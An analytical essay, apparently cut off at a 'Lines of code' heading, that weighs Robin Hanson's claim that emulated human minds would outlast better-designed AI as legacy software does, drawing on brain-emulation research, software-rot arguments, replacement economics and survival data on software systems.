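# The legacy-software analogy: would emulated minds persist after better AI designs exist?

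## Emulated minds, engineered AI and legacy software

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to build a model of it and run that model on a computer. If it works, the model talks, remembers and does its job much as the scanned person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a model an "em", and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which ems have become cheap enough to take over most jobs from people. Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That order of arrival is harder to assume now than it was in 2016, and even on Hanson's timetable the other kinds of AI presumably catch up at some point. If they do, and their designs are cleaner than the one evolution gave us, why would anyone keep running copies of human minds?

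Hanson thinks emulated minds would stay in use after better AI designs exist, much as old software does. Firms and governments keep old programs running long after engineers know how to design better ones, because the old programs work and replacing them is expensive.

### What an emulation is

An emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A generic model, with typical cells in typical places, would not have any person's memories or training, and the economy Hanson describes relies on copies of people who are already very good at something. The copy therefore has to carry over the person's brain software, meaning whatever in the brain's structure produces its behaviour, both the machinery that evolution built and what a lifetime of learning has added.

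In the science journalist John Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says there are two ways to get an old program's abilities onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write new software that works that way. Or she can write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer look like the old one to the old software. To run a 1980s console game on a laptop, for example, she can make the laptop carry out each of a fairly short list of instructions as the console's processor did, without knowing the rules that move the game's monsters. The game then runs as it did on the console, including its bugs.

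In a brain, the types of cell correspond to the processor's instructions, and the pattern of connections between cells corresponds to the game. Hanson argues that engineers could therefore make an em if they understood how each type of cell processes signals, even if they didn't understand why billions of cells together produce a particular behavior. Emulating a brain is harder than emulating a console in one respect, because console makers wrote manuals for their processors and no equivalent exists for neurons. Also, a good console emulator reproduces the old machine step for step, whereas a brain model would be an approximation, and how fine it must be is an open question.

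In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists three technologies that the project needs. None is good enough yet, but he thinks all three are plausible within roughly a century.

Brain emulation needs many cheap, fast, parallel computers. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a model at human scale would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about ten billion billion operations per second. Memory and the speed of the links between chips limit emulation more than processing speed does. Such estimates are based on fairly simple models of each neuron, so they would rise if a faithful copy needed more detail.

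It also needs scans of individual brains, fine enough to show which cells connect to which others and with enough chemical detail to tell cell types apart. Current methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces each cell through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading used to account for most of the cost. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading a further $7–21 billion. Better software has since brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, according to the full version of the 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

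An emulation also needs a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Even if, as Hanson argues, emulating a brain doesn't require understanding the whole of it, it does require understanding the parts, which is difficult. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, note that two synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) can look alike in a scan and still behave differently. Inferring their behaviour from recorded activity doesn't solve the problem, because many different model settings fit the same recordings. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict a cell's electrical properties from its structure and molecules. The training data would need to come from tissue that had been tested for its responses and then scanned in molecular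 detail, across hundreds of classes of synapse, and no such collection exists.

If all three technologies reach the required level, they would produce ems whose inner workings nobody could do much to change. In the talk, Hanson assumes that an em's owner can only switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow. Nobody could combine one person's musical skill with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. The book allows a limited set of tweaks but no useful reorganization. Hanson says this is a simplifying assumption, but it follows naturally from how ems are made, because engineers who copy a mind without knowing how it works have little idea how to separate its parts.

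### Where the research stands

Researchers have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, only for small nervous systems. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. The largest by number of neurons is the map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which a consortium announced in September 2026. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and are still reconstructing the wiring. In the mouse, researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. In humans,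 they have mapped a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Simulations are also most advanced for worms and flies. Worm models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain predict neural responses in feeding and grooming. Human-scale simulations use simplified cells and test only whether the hardware can run them. Researchers still lack the map and molecular detail needed for a human emulation, and the recordings of activity needed to check it; no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. Mapping a zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100, and at that price mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, before allowing for their larger size and more complex shapes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human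 brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, probably in a few decades.

Cost aside, some researchers doubt that anyone will soon measure a whole human brain at this level of detail. In a review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that models of individual people will probably combine detailed maps of a few small regions with statistical averages for the rest and MRI images of the person's whole brain (described in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). Such a model might be very useful in medicine, but it is hard to see how it could hold a person's professional skills if those depend on the particular connections that averaging loses.

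It can also be hard to tell when an emulation has succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only gives the right outputs, and an emulation if it gives them through the same internal causes as the original. A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily the two are confused. The San Francisco company Eon Systems announced a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the wiring, the number of synapses per connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and one simple equation for how a neuron fires.

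The underlying brain model is serious work from a Berkeley group. It gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Even so, when researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Some of the model's other predictions held up in live flies, and some failed.

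The walking is weaker evidence. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon connected the brain to the body using deep reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used the same kind of training to connect a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, which also walked. So walking is little evidence that the simulated fly brain is producing the movement. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who wrote the survey with four others, conceded that the model is not a full copy of a fly.

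### The vocabulary of old software

Engineered AI is AI that people write or train rather than copy from a particular brain. A spam filter is engineered AI whether it works from a hand-written list of suspicious words or learned from a million sorted emails. Training on one person's output does not turn engineered AI into an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up an answer, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain.

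Suppose a furniture shop has tracked its stock with the same program since 1994. The program is a legacy system, meaning old software that is still in use although better designs exist, because replacing it would be costly or risky. Over the years, people have added things to it, such as a discount for one school district and a warning about a supplier that never delivers in August, and most of those people have left.

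If the owner hires someone to build a new program to do the old one's job, that is a rewrite. The programmer has to learn about the school district's discount, or the district will notice that it is missing. If she instead moves the old program to a new machine or programming language and keeps its behaviour the same, that is a port, and the discount carries over even if she never notices it. In these terms, emulation is a way of porting brain software.

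Anyone can add a new line of sofas to the shop's program in a minute. But the program stores a single price for each item, and every screen, invoice and report relies on that, so charging different customers different prices would mean changing nearly the whole program. The sofas are content, which is easy to add to or alter, while the single price is part of the architecture, which is hard to change without changing the rest of the system.

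How much of a system is hard to change in this way depends on its modularity, which is how far people can change one part with little effect on the others. If the shop's program keeps receipt-printing separate from everything else, the owner can buy a new printer without anyone changing the stock records. Programmers call a program whose parts are all tangled together "spaghetti code", and Hanson used the phrase, speaking to Horgan, to describe what evolution gave humans.

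An economic doubling is the time the world economy takes to double in size, and Hanson uses it to measure how long things last. He estimates that a doubling took about a quarter of a million years when people lived by foraging and about a thousand when they farmed, and that it takes about 15 years now. A program written in 1981 and still running in 2026 has therefore lasted about three doublings. Hanson expects an em economy to double every month or so, which would fit as many doublings into one year as 180 years do at the present rate. Brain software could therefore last for many doublings but only a few years.

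### The analogy

Hanson compares brain software to the legacy systems that companies keep using. It does a huge number of useful things, nobody knows quite how, and building a replacement from scratch would be costly and risky, like rewriting any big old program. He argues that once emulation lets people port brain software to computers, they will keep using it long after better-designed engineered AI exists.

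The analogy depends on how long old software really lasts and on whether AI that learns from data needs any rewriting at all. Most programmers can name a program that has run for forty years, but programs switched off after five are easily forgotten, so the memorable examples don't show how long software usually lasts. Hanson's case also depends on whether the surviving programs stay useful or just become harder to change. The programmer in the furniture shop had to discover each rule before she could rebuild it, and that labour is much of what keeps the old program in place. A trained system learns its rules from examples. If it can learn most of what human brains know how to do this way, the labour of rewriting might not protect brains from replacement as it protects the shop's program.

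## Hanson's case for the long survival of brain software

Hanson made his case mainly in four posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* (2016) argued that the future would resemble people for longer if ems arrived before other software had taken most jobs. *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, from late August 2017 or soon after, considered how brain software would do once it ran on the same computers as other software. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* and, later the same year, *Why Age of Em Will Happen* explained why he thought it would do well. In a February 2024 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is AGI Far?*, he was still comparing brains to legacy software.

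The argument is spread across the posts, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Brain software will one day run on the same computers as other software, so slow biological hardware will no longer hold it back.
2. People who design systems will then choose, job by job, whichever kind of software is most cost-effective.
3. Brain software is the product of an enormous search by evolution. It is better organised than the code programmers write and rots more slowly, so it is very good at broad, stable jobs.
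4. Nobody can easily take it apart and reuse the pieces, and for a long time it would cost an unrealistic amount to write anything as good.
5. Jobs vary a great deal, and so do both kinds of software, so engineered AI could be better on average and still be worse at many jobs.
6. Languages, firms, laws and governments suit human minds, so replacing the minds would mean changing much else too.
7. No single team will suddenly invent a system that beats everything else at nearly every job.

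If these claims are right, brain software will still do a good share of the world's mental work for many economic doublings after other software has taken over most of it. The first two claims follow fairly easily if emulation works and the economy stays competitive. Hanson accepts that people might arrange a less competitive future, but he thinks this would be hard. The other claims need more defence.

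### How evolution and programmers add code

Brains take up scarce space and use a lot of energy, so they could not keep growing. They also have no separation between hardware and software, so a new ability needs physical space, whereas an engineer can load a new program onto an old machine. Hanson concludes that evolution could add new software only by adding more brain, deleting something old, or finding a more compact way to do what the brain already did.

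Suppose the furniture shop's stock program has to fit into a fixed amount of memory, and the memory is full. The owner now wants the program to handle returns. The programmer has no room for a separate returns section, so she has to notice that a return is a sale with the signs reversed, and write one routine that does both. The program gets shorter, and if she later improves the way it handles sales, returns improve too. But nobody can lift out the returns code and use it in another shop, because the same routine also handles sales.

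Programmers use the term "abstraction" for replacing several similar routines with one general routine. Hanson thinks brains went through something like this repeatedly over eons, because there was never much room for separate routines. As a result, he thinks, their code is very well integrated but not very modular.

A programmer today has plenty of computer memory. She looks for existing code to adapt, and if there isn't any, she writes her own. She keeps the new code fairly separate from the old so that a change to one won't break the other. This also makes her work easier to check, because programmers check code largely by imagining what a small piece will do when it runs, which is much easier if the piece doesn't depend on many others. She puts only some thought into organising the code well, because the program will probably need replacing before the benefits of a really good design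 outweigh the effort.

Programs need replacing because of what Hanson calls software rot, in which a program becomes harder to change usefully as changes accumulate. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he distinguishes architecture from content and explains that as people add content to suit an architecture, the architecture gets harder to change, until they have to start again if they want a different one. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees, and points to Linux and Apache as old programs that have become more flexible. Programmers can slow the rot by refactoring, which means reorganising a program without replacing it. In an August 2025 interview, Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, Hanson accepted that replacing a system piece by piece can work, but said that it only delays the system's end.

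Hanson thinks that what a person learns over a lifetime rots, since people become less mentally flexible as they age. But he sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved machinery that people learn with, because babies still seem to learn perfectly well after a very long history of changes to the brain. In a post about decay on Overcoming Bias, he makes a similar point about species. If every species became less adaptable each time it adapted, life would have lost its ability to cope with change long ago. Some generalist species have evidently avoided this. He suspects that they have no easy way of doing so, and that adaptability has lasted through a wasteful process in which the lineages that rotted died out.

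An em would contain both the brain's evolved machinery and the learning that rots. Hanson guessed in *The Age of Em* that an individual em would become fragile after a few centuries of experienced time, and that a fresh scan of a young human would then replace it. So he expects brain software to persist as a kind of software even as individual minds wear out.

*Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), the podcast's own page for the August interview, quotes Hanson as saying that systems rot and "in the end we usually just throw them away". If brain software were just like other old software, we should expect people to throw it away too. Old programs illustrate the cost of replacing something that nobody fully understands, but Hanson bases his claim that brain software will last a long time on the idea that brains rot more slowly than old programs.

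He also describes the brain in two ways that don't fit together easily. In 2016, on a mailing list, he compared it to decades-old financial spaghetti code of which you have only the object code, the machine instructions without the readable text a programmer wrote (Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*). Even with dozens of examples, he said, it would be very hard to work out a generic financial system from them. Later, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he called the brain "a marvel of integration and abstraction". Both kinds of system would be hard to take apart, but spaghetti code is badly organised and a marvel of integration presumably isn't. A cleaner design might beat a spaghetti brain quite easily once someone finds one, but such a design may not exist if the brain is already a marvel of integration.

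A shortage of space doesn't settle whether the brain is well organised or merely compact. When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. The resulting code was compact but poorly organised, and later programmers had to make many repairs before the year 2000. Hanson can reply that evolution had far longer to find good designs than those programmers did. But he also says that brains survive local damage better than programs do, perhaps because they have more redundancy. A severe shortage of space should have removed that redundancy, which abstraction is meant to reduce. The two claims may be compatible if the redundancy is among cells and the economy is in what the cells compute, but he doesn't say so. As a test, he suggests that code written by other programs should be even more modular than human code and rot even faster.

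### Which jobs each kind of code would win

Hanson uses these differences to forecast which tasks brain software and artificial code would each do if both had the same hardware. He uses "artificial code" to mean everything that people write for computers. He presents most of the forecast as weak tendencies, all else being equal.

| Feature of the job | Kind of code it favours | Hanson's reason |
|---|---|---|
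| Small, simple and self-contained | Artificial code | An em uses a whole brain even for simple steps |
| Needs fast, exact communication on a scale larger than one brain | Artificial code | Brains communicate well internally but slowly and unreliably with each other |
| Changes quickly | Artificial code | Someone would have to write new code soon anyway, so rot matters less |
| Old, stable and long-lasting | Brain software | It evolved for old problems and rots slowly |
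| Needs a wide view of the situation | Brain software | It is better integrated |
| Depends on many other jobs that brains do | Brain software | Each kind of code works more easily with its own kind |

In most organisations, the narrow, fast-changing jobs are near the bottom and the broad, stable ones near the top. Hanson therefore expects brains to handle the big picture and artificial code to handle the details. In a delivery company, software might plan each van's route while ems decide which towns to serve and how to respond to a strike. Hanson thinks brains would also have an advantage in tangled jobs low in the hierarchy. A junior dispatcher, for example, may deal all day with drivers, customers, mechanics and the police.

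Hanson's forecast is mainly about brains and hand-written code. His post has one sentence on code derived from statistical analysis of large datasets, which he describes as a small part of the total. Language models are built that way and take on broad, loosely worded jobs, so they are hard to place in his table.

Many people think human-like software would obviously lose such a contest. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* Hanson lists the usual reasons, such as that other software could have more reliable memory and fewer biases, and could be easier to understand and modify. He then asked his Twitter followers two questions. Only about a quarter expected software like that in our brains to lose badly to software like that we write now. Most of the pessimists about human-like software expected whole new categories of software to appear and win.

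Hanson found this odd, because the usual reasons don't favour a new category over existing software. Ordinary software already has a reliable memory, for example, and a new category would start with less investment behind it. He concluded that people were mostly expressing a general belief that competition and innovation bring a lot of change. That may fairly describe his followers, but an informal poll can't show that the belief is wrong. If people can't name what will replace brain software, that is also only weak evidence that it will last, since people in 1990 couldn't have named most of the software they would be using in 2016.

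### Why a better technology may not take the whole market

Even if engineered AI were better than brain software on average, brain software could survive in the jobs where it was still better. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson points out that some new technologies replace old ones almost completely while others don't. Nearly all miles driven are on asphalt, though a lot of road is still gravel. Air conditioning has displaced thick walls and fans in hot, rich places. But people still walk despite cars and trains, builders still use wood despite steel, and sales of paper books were still growing when he wrote, despite e-books.

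Hanson argues that an old technology lasts when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from use to use. As an invented example, suppose the advantage follows a bell curve across uses, and the old technology keeps the uses where the advantage is below zero. If the average advantage is twice the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the old technology keeps about 2 percent of uses. If the average equals the standard deviation, it keeps about 16 percent, and if the average is a third of the standard deviation, about 37 percent.

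With the same numbers, the change could be gradual. If the two technologies start out equal and the new one's average advantage grows by a tenth of a standard deviation each time the economy doubles, the old technology's share falls from half to 16 percent after ten doublings and to about 2 percent after twenty.

Hanson expects the spread to be large because mental work covers a huge range of jobs, and both human minds and computer programs vary widely. He compares mental work to physical work, which no general machine took over all at once. Machines have been displacing people there for a long time, and people still do many important tasks by hand.

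Humans with biological brains are an exception. Computer hardware has improved quickly while brain hardware has hardly improved, and this raises computers' average advantage over humans without making it vary more between jobs. It could therefore push people out of most jobs fairly fast. Ems wouldn't have this problem because they would run on the same hardware as their competitors. Hanson even expects ems to take back many jobs that humans had recently lost to computers, because ems would soon be much cheaper than humans. The order of arrival therefore matters less than it does in *The Age of Em*. If engineered AI comes first and takes most jobs, there could still be plenty left for ems when they arrive.

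Uniform improvement could come from software too, and that would be a serious problem for the argument. Hanson considers the case where a research team finds a few key insights and quickly builds an artificial general intelligence that does almost every mental job better than anything else. He calls the idea "pretty crazy" because innovation in computer science has been about as gradual as in other fields. But gradual innovation could also produce uniform improvement. If several companies steadily improved one general method, and it got better at most jobs together, the average advantage would rise with little change in the spread. Brain software would then lose its remaining jobs much faster than paper has lost ground to e-books.

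One of Hanson's examples also fits poorly with the comparison to legacy software. He lists new versions of software, mentioning Windows 10 and Windows 8, among the technologies that dominate their predecessors, and says that such technologies usually arrive as a single large change. But a new version of Windows keeps much of the old one and runs most of the same programs, so customers can switch without rebuilding everything they do. Replacing a brain with a quite different kind of AI might be more like replacing the shop's stock program than like upgrading Windows.

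### What the 80 percent estimate covers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5 percent without assuming them. He was much more confident in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, where he gave an unconditional 80 percent chance that the book would be a useful guide and offered to bet on it at even odds.

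Hanson claims that within the first D economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when em work earns more than X percent of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide to the world of that period. He doesn't specify D or X. Elsewhere in the post, he says that his scenario would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared, which suggests that X need not be large.

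Ems could earn a large share of income for a few doublings, lose it all to engineered AI, and still satisfy the claim, so the 80 percent is not the probability that brain software will outlast better AI designs. It also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5 percent, which was about a share of future situations. Nobody could settle the bet without values for D and X. It's reasonable to take the estimate as a sign that Hanson had become much more confident, but we can't infer from it how long he expects ems to last.

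### When it pays to replace a system

A firm should rewrite an old system if the present value of the savings exceeds the cost of the rewrite. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose rewriting a system costs a firm 300 and saves it 40 a year forever. If the firm can earn 5 percent a year on its money elsewhere, it would need to invest 800 to receive 40 a year, so the savings are worth 800 and it should rewrite the system. If it can earn 20 percent, an investment of 200 would bring in the same 40, so the savings are worth only 200 and it should keep the old system, even though that system is equally wasteful in both cases. The decision changes at an interest rate of about 13 percent, where the savings are worth 300, the same as the cost of the rewrite.

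Suppose the rewrite has a 50 percent chance of failing, and that if it fails the firm loses its 300 and saves nothing. The expected value of the savings halves, to 400 at 5 percent interest and 100 at 20 percent. Rewriting is still worthwhile at 5 percent, but by a much smaller margin, and it stops being worthwhile above about 6.7 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance of success, *S* the yearly saving, *r* the interest rate and *C* the cost, the firm should rewrite when *pS/r* is greater than *C*.

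Experienced programmers often think the chance of failure is higher than 50 percent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, says that in his experience rewrites from scratch rarely work. The old program has to keep running during the rewrite, and it keeps changing, so the new team is always trying to catch up. Hanson gave the same reason in the 2025 interview.

Hanson expects an em economy to grow very fast, and fast growth usually goes with high interest rates. Those rates wouldn't necessarily make old systems safer, because a faster economy also raises the yearly savings from replacing them. The old system was safer at 20 percent interest when a better one saved the firm 40 a year. If the whole economy runs four times as fast, the firm does four times as much business each year, and the better system saves it 160 a year. At 20 percent interest, that is worth 800, the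 same as 40 a year at 5 percent.

The time a rewrite takes can still matter, but a faster economy favours the old system only if rewriting doesn't speed up as much. Suppose the rewrite takes six years and has no risk of failure. In the slow economy, savings worth 800 in six years are worth about 600 now, so the rewrite is a good investment. If everything speeds up fourfold, including the programmers, the rewrite takes a year and a half and the savings are still worth about 600. But if interest rates and business speed up while the programmers still need six years, the savings are worth only about 270 now, which is less than the rewrite costs.

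Hanson's other writing suggests that software development would mostly keep up. In *Em Software Engineering Bleg*, a 2014 request for advice from programmers, he assumed that ems would write the software and that the cost of renting them would fall about as fast as the cost of other computer hardware, unlike the cost of human programmers today. He also assumed that hardware speed would rise more slowly than hardware cost fell, so a firm might find it easier to hire more programmers than faster ones, and a large team can't always finish sooner than a small one. Some testing also can't be sped up, such as seeing how a system copes with a real winter. These are reasons to expect some delay, but not to think that high interest rates would protect old systems in general. *The Age of Em* predicts that an em economy would replace inefficient things "more aggressively" than ours does, in a passage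 that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*.

The rule is also harder to apply to minds because an em can have many copies. The furniture shop has to pay for its new program out of the savings of one shop, but an em economy might have a million copies of the same accountant. If engineered AI could save 1 a year on each copy, replacing them all would save a million a year, and at 20 percent interest it would be worth spending up to 5 million to do it. The more copies there are, the more a substitute is worth. To protect brain software, the cost of building a substitute would have to be enormous, or the copies would have to do such different jobs that no single substitute could serve them all. Hanson says the necessary investment would be unrealistically large for a long time, but he doesn't estimate it.

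### Institutions that suit human minds

The cost of replacing a system includes the cost of changing whatever depends on it. If the furniture shop's accountant and suppliers have built spreadsheets around the old program's reports, a new program that produces different reports will cost them money too. In the illustration, the firm expected savings worth 400 from a rewrite that cost 300, given a 50 percent risk of failure and 5 percent interest. If it must also spend 150 on changing whatever depends on the program, the total cost of 450 exceeds the savings, and it should keep the old program.

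In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson says he thinks a great deal has been built around human minds, including language, firms, law and government. A contract, for example, assumes parties who can understand a promise and want to avoid being sued. He says ordinary software has a similar advantage because people have spent a long time matching it to computer hardware.

Hanson argues that if ems arrive early, systems for work, trade, war and politics would stay suited to minds like ours for longer, because cheap ems would lead designers to use minds where they would otherwise have used ordinary software. He compares this to the position of an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wanted to influence the software of 2016. She should have hoped that Microsoft's operating systems would stay dominant, because others would then keep building on designs compatible with hers. If new systems from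 other companies took over quickly, more would be redesigned from scratch. A young engineer with the same ambition should have hoped for that quick takeover, since she could join the new companies and make the early design choices there.

This kind of entrenchment can last even when everyone would be better off changing. In *Long Legacies* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes standards that persist because anyone who abandoned them alone would lose too much, and people can't coordinate to abandon them together. He suggests that base ten arithmetic or the ASCII code for text could conceivably last for trillions of years. Firms that deal with each other through human language and law might be similarly unable to switch.

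A reader of *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would not have occurred if people had gone straight from walking to cars. If horses had little lasting influence, ems might not have much either. The reply, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, was that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people hadn't changed much to accommodate them.

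I don't think that reply fully answers the objection.

When cars replaced horses, most stables, water troughs and farriers disappeared from cities, but the roads stayed because cars could use them too. People may likewise keep the arrangements that suit human minds, such as speech, contracts and job titles, while replacing the minds that use them. A firm would not have to reorganize to use an engineered AI that could hold a conversation and work to a contract. Entrenchment protects brain software only in jobs where its replacement can't use the existing arrangements.

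### How long Hanson means

Hanson claims that brain software may have a long future, measured in economic doublings, but he does not claim that it will last forever. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he accepts that artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code. He adds that if ems exist by then, the descendants of brain code may have improved too.

Those descendants might not be much like us. Hanson expects ems to look for useful ways to take apart and modify brain emulations, and to succeed more than humans would have. Later software might then combine parts or design ideas from brains with parts written by programmers. He counts this as a human legacy, and it may well be one, but it is a weaker kind of survival than whole human minds continuing to do jobs. In the post on decay, he also says that the ability to redesign brains substantially might end the age of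 em. If the redesigned brains also had to be free of rot, the redesign could take longer, which would prolong the age.

The next age might come soon. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as saying that a further jump to even faster growth might plausibly come within a year or two of the transition to an AI or em economy. If that economy doubled every month, the jump would come after 12 to 24 doublings.

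## How long software systems and lines of code last

Stories about forty-year-old programs are a poor guide to how long software usually lasts. Some researchers have measured how long organisations keep a whole system, and others have followed individual lines of code inside one. The answers can differ a lot. For example, the furniture shop could keep its stock program for thirty years while programmers replaced nearly every line, or scrap it after five years with most of the original lines intact. Hanson compares brain software to whole systems, but lines are much easier to count because the tools that programmers use to store code keep a dated record of every change.

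### Counting systems that are still running

The average lifetime of software is hard to calculate because many programs are still in use. Suppose ten furniture shops each have a program to track their stock. Two shops replaced theirs after two years, one replaced its program after five, and three kept theirs for longer. The other four installed theirs only three years ago and still use them. What share of the programs last more than five years?

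If a researcher counts the four recent programs as having ended at three years, she treats working programs as failed and finds that only three of the ten lasted past five years, or 30 percent. If she leaves the four out, she gets three of six, or 50 percent, but ignores that all four survived the two-year point, when other programs failed. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, includes each program for as long as it has been observed. Eight of the ten programs lasted past two years, and three of the four survivors with a long enough history lasted past five. Multiplying 8/10 by 3/4 gives 60 percent.

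A survival curve plots the share of systems still in use against their age. It starts at 100 percent, and the half-life, or median lifetime, is the age at which it falls to 50 percent. If the risk of replacement is the same at every age, half of the remaining systems are replaced in each further half-life.

The constant-risk case shows why a few old survivors are weak evidence that systems usually last a long time. Suppose firms replace about 9.5 percent of the remaining systems each year, so that systems last ten years on average. After forty years, about 1.8 percent are still running. If a country's firms started 10,000 such systems in 1986, about 180 would still be running today, enough for most programmers to have heard of one.

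Judging typical lifetimes from those 180 would be survivorship bias. People who work with software every day are prone to the same bias. Suppose a firm starts ten systems a year, and nine of them last two years while the tenth lasts forty. After forty years, the firm would be running 18 short-lived systems and 40 long-lived ones. A programmer there would spend most of her time on long-lived systems, even though nine in ten of the firm's systems last only two years. Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, makes this point in a blog post, *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years* (2025). He adds that developers tend to resist the idea that most software has a short life.

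### Whole systems

*Software lifetime and its evolution process over generations* (Tamai and Torimitsu, 1992) is an early survey of how long software lasts and why organisations replace it. It points out that a program's evolution usually continues in the new program that replaces it. Hanson similarly expects fresh scans to replace worn-out ems while brain software as a kind continues. The lifetimes of single systems therefore test only part of his claim.

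Researchers in Norway surveyed organisations about their main business systems every five years from 1993 to 2013, using many of the questions that American researchers had asked since the 1970s. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, compare the 2013 results with the earlier ones. For the 2013 survey, researchers wrote to 388 organisations and got 68 usable replies, typically from heads of IT.

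| Survey | Average age of systems in use | Average age of systems that organisations were replacing | Share of systems over ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 4.6 years | 8.5 years | 9% |
| 1998 | 6.4 years | 7.7 years | 18% |
| 2003 | 3.9 years | 5.5 years | 8% |
| 2008 | 5.0 years | 6.8 years | 7% |
| 2013 | 5.8 years | 9.1 years | 12% |

The age of a system still in use isn't its lifetime, because the system hasn't ended yet. The ages of systems about to be retired are closer to lifetimes, though they leave out any system that was fifteen years old at the time but will last forty. These ages suggest that a Norwegian business system typically lasted less than a decade. American systems may have lasted somewhat longer. In a 1989 study of twelve American companies, which Veld and Krogstie use for comparison, 26 percent of systems were over ten years old.

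The organisations also routinely replaced systems, despite the cost and risk. In 2013, 58 of the 96 new systems they were building were replacements for old ones. Veld and Krogstie put the share of existing systems being replaced at 13 percent, but 13 percent of the 749 existing systems is about 96, the number of all new systems. The share is about 8 percent if each of the 58 replacements took over from one old system, and higher if some took over from several.

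Many organisations probably avoided the full cost of a rewrite by buying a package and adjusting it. Such packages made up 42 percent of main systems by 2013, up from 28 percent in 1993. A supplier can spread the cost of building a package over all its customers, just as the developer of a substitute for a widely copied emulated mind could spread the cost over every copy.

In 2013 the managers' highest-rated reasons for replacing a system were the need to integrate systems with each other and the burden of maintaining the old one. Hanson expects an old system's connections to other things to entrench it, but these organisations replaced systems partly because they connected badly.

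A whole kind of software can also become rare quickly. COBOL, the standard business programming language for decades, accounted for 49 percent of the Norwegian systems in 1993 and 0.5 percent in 2003. The rise to 6.3 percent in 2013 probably reflects a change in who answered, since each survey was small and few organisations took part twice.

Jones has estimated half-lives of at least five years for IBM mainframe applications up to 1992, at least three years for Google's services and seven years for Microsoft's products. For Google, he took a website's list of products the company has closed and removed 20 hardware products, which left 134 services. The Microsoft figure comes from a similar list of 141 products.

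These lists contain only discontinued products, which is the opposite of survivorship bias. As Jones explains, this doesn't distort the half-life if a company closes roughly the same percentage of its products every year, but otherwise the estimate could be too short. The Microsoft list also contains hardly any products that closed before 2000, so it misses many short-lived ones, which lengthens the estimate.

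In a later post, *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025), Jones describes a survival study in which Thakur and colleagues followed 14,418 scientific open-source projects. They treated a project as abandoned once nobody had changed its code for six months. Code written for a particular publication had a half-life of just over two years, compared with about four and a half years for code that served one scientific field and about six for infrastructure, which other projects build on. Six months without changes is a poor test for legacy systems, because a program that works and needs no changes would count as abandoned even if many people still used it.

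Open-source projects may also differ from the private systems Hanson has in mind. In a comment under *source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020), Jones says that nearly all data on software lifetimes comes from open source. He also says he knows of many banking systems that lasted a year or two, or never went into use. Banks are known for their old software, but few outsiders would hear of the systems that failed.

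### Lines of code

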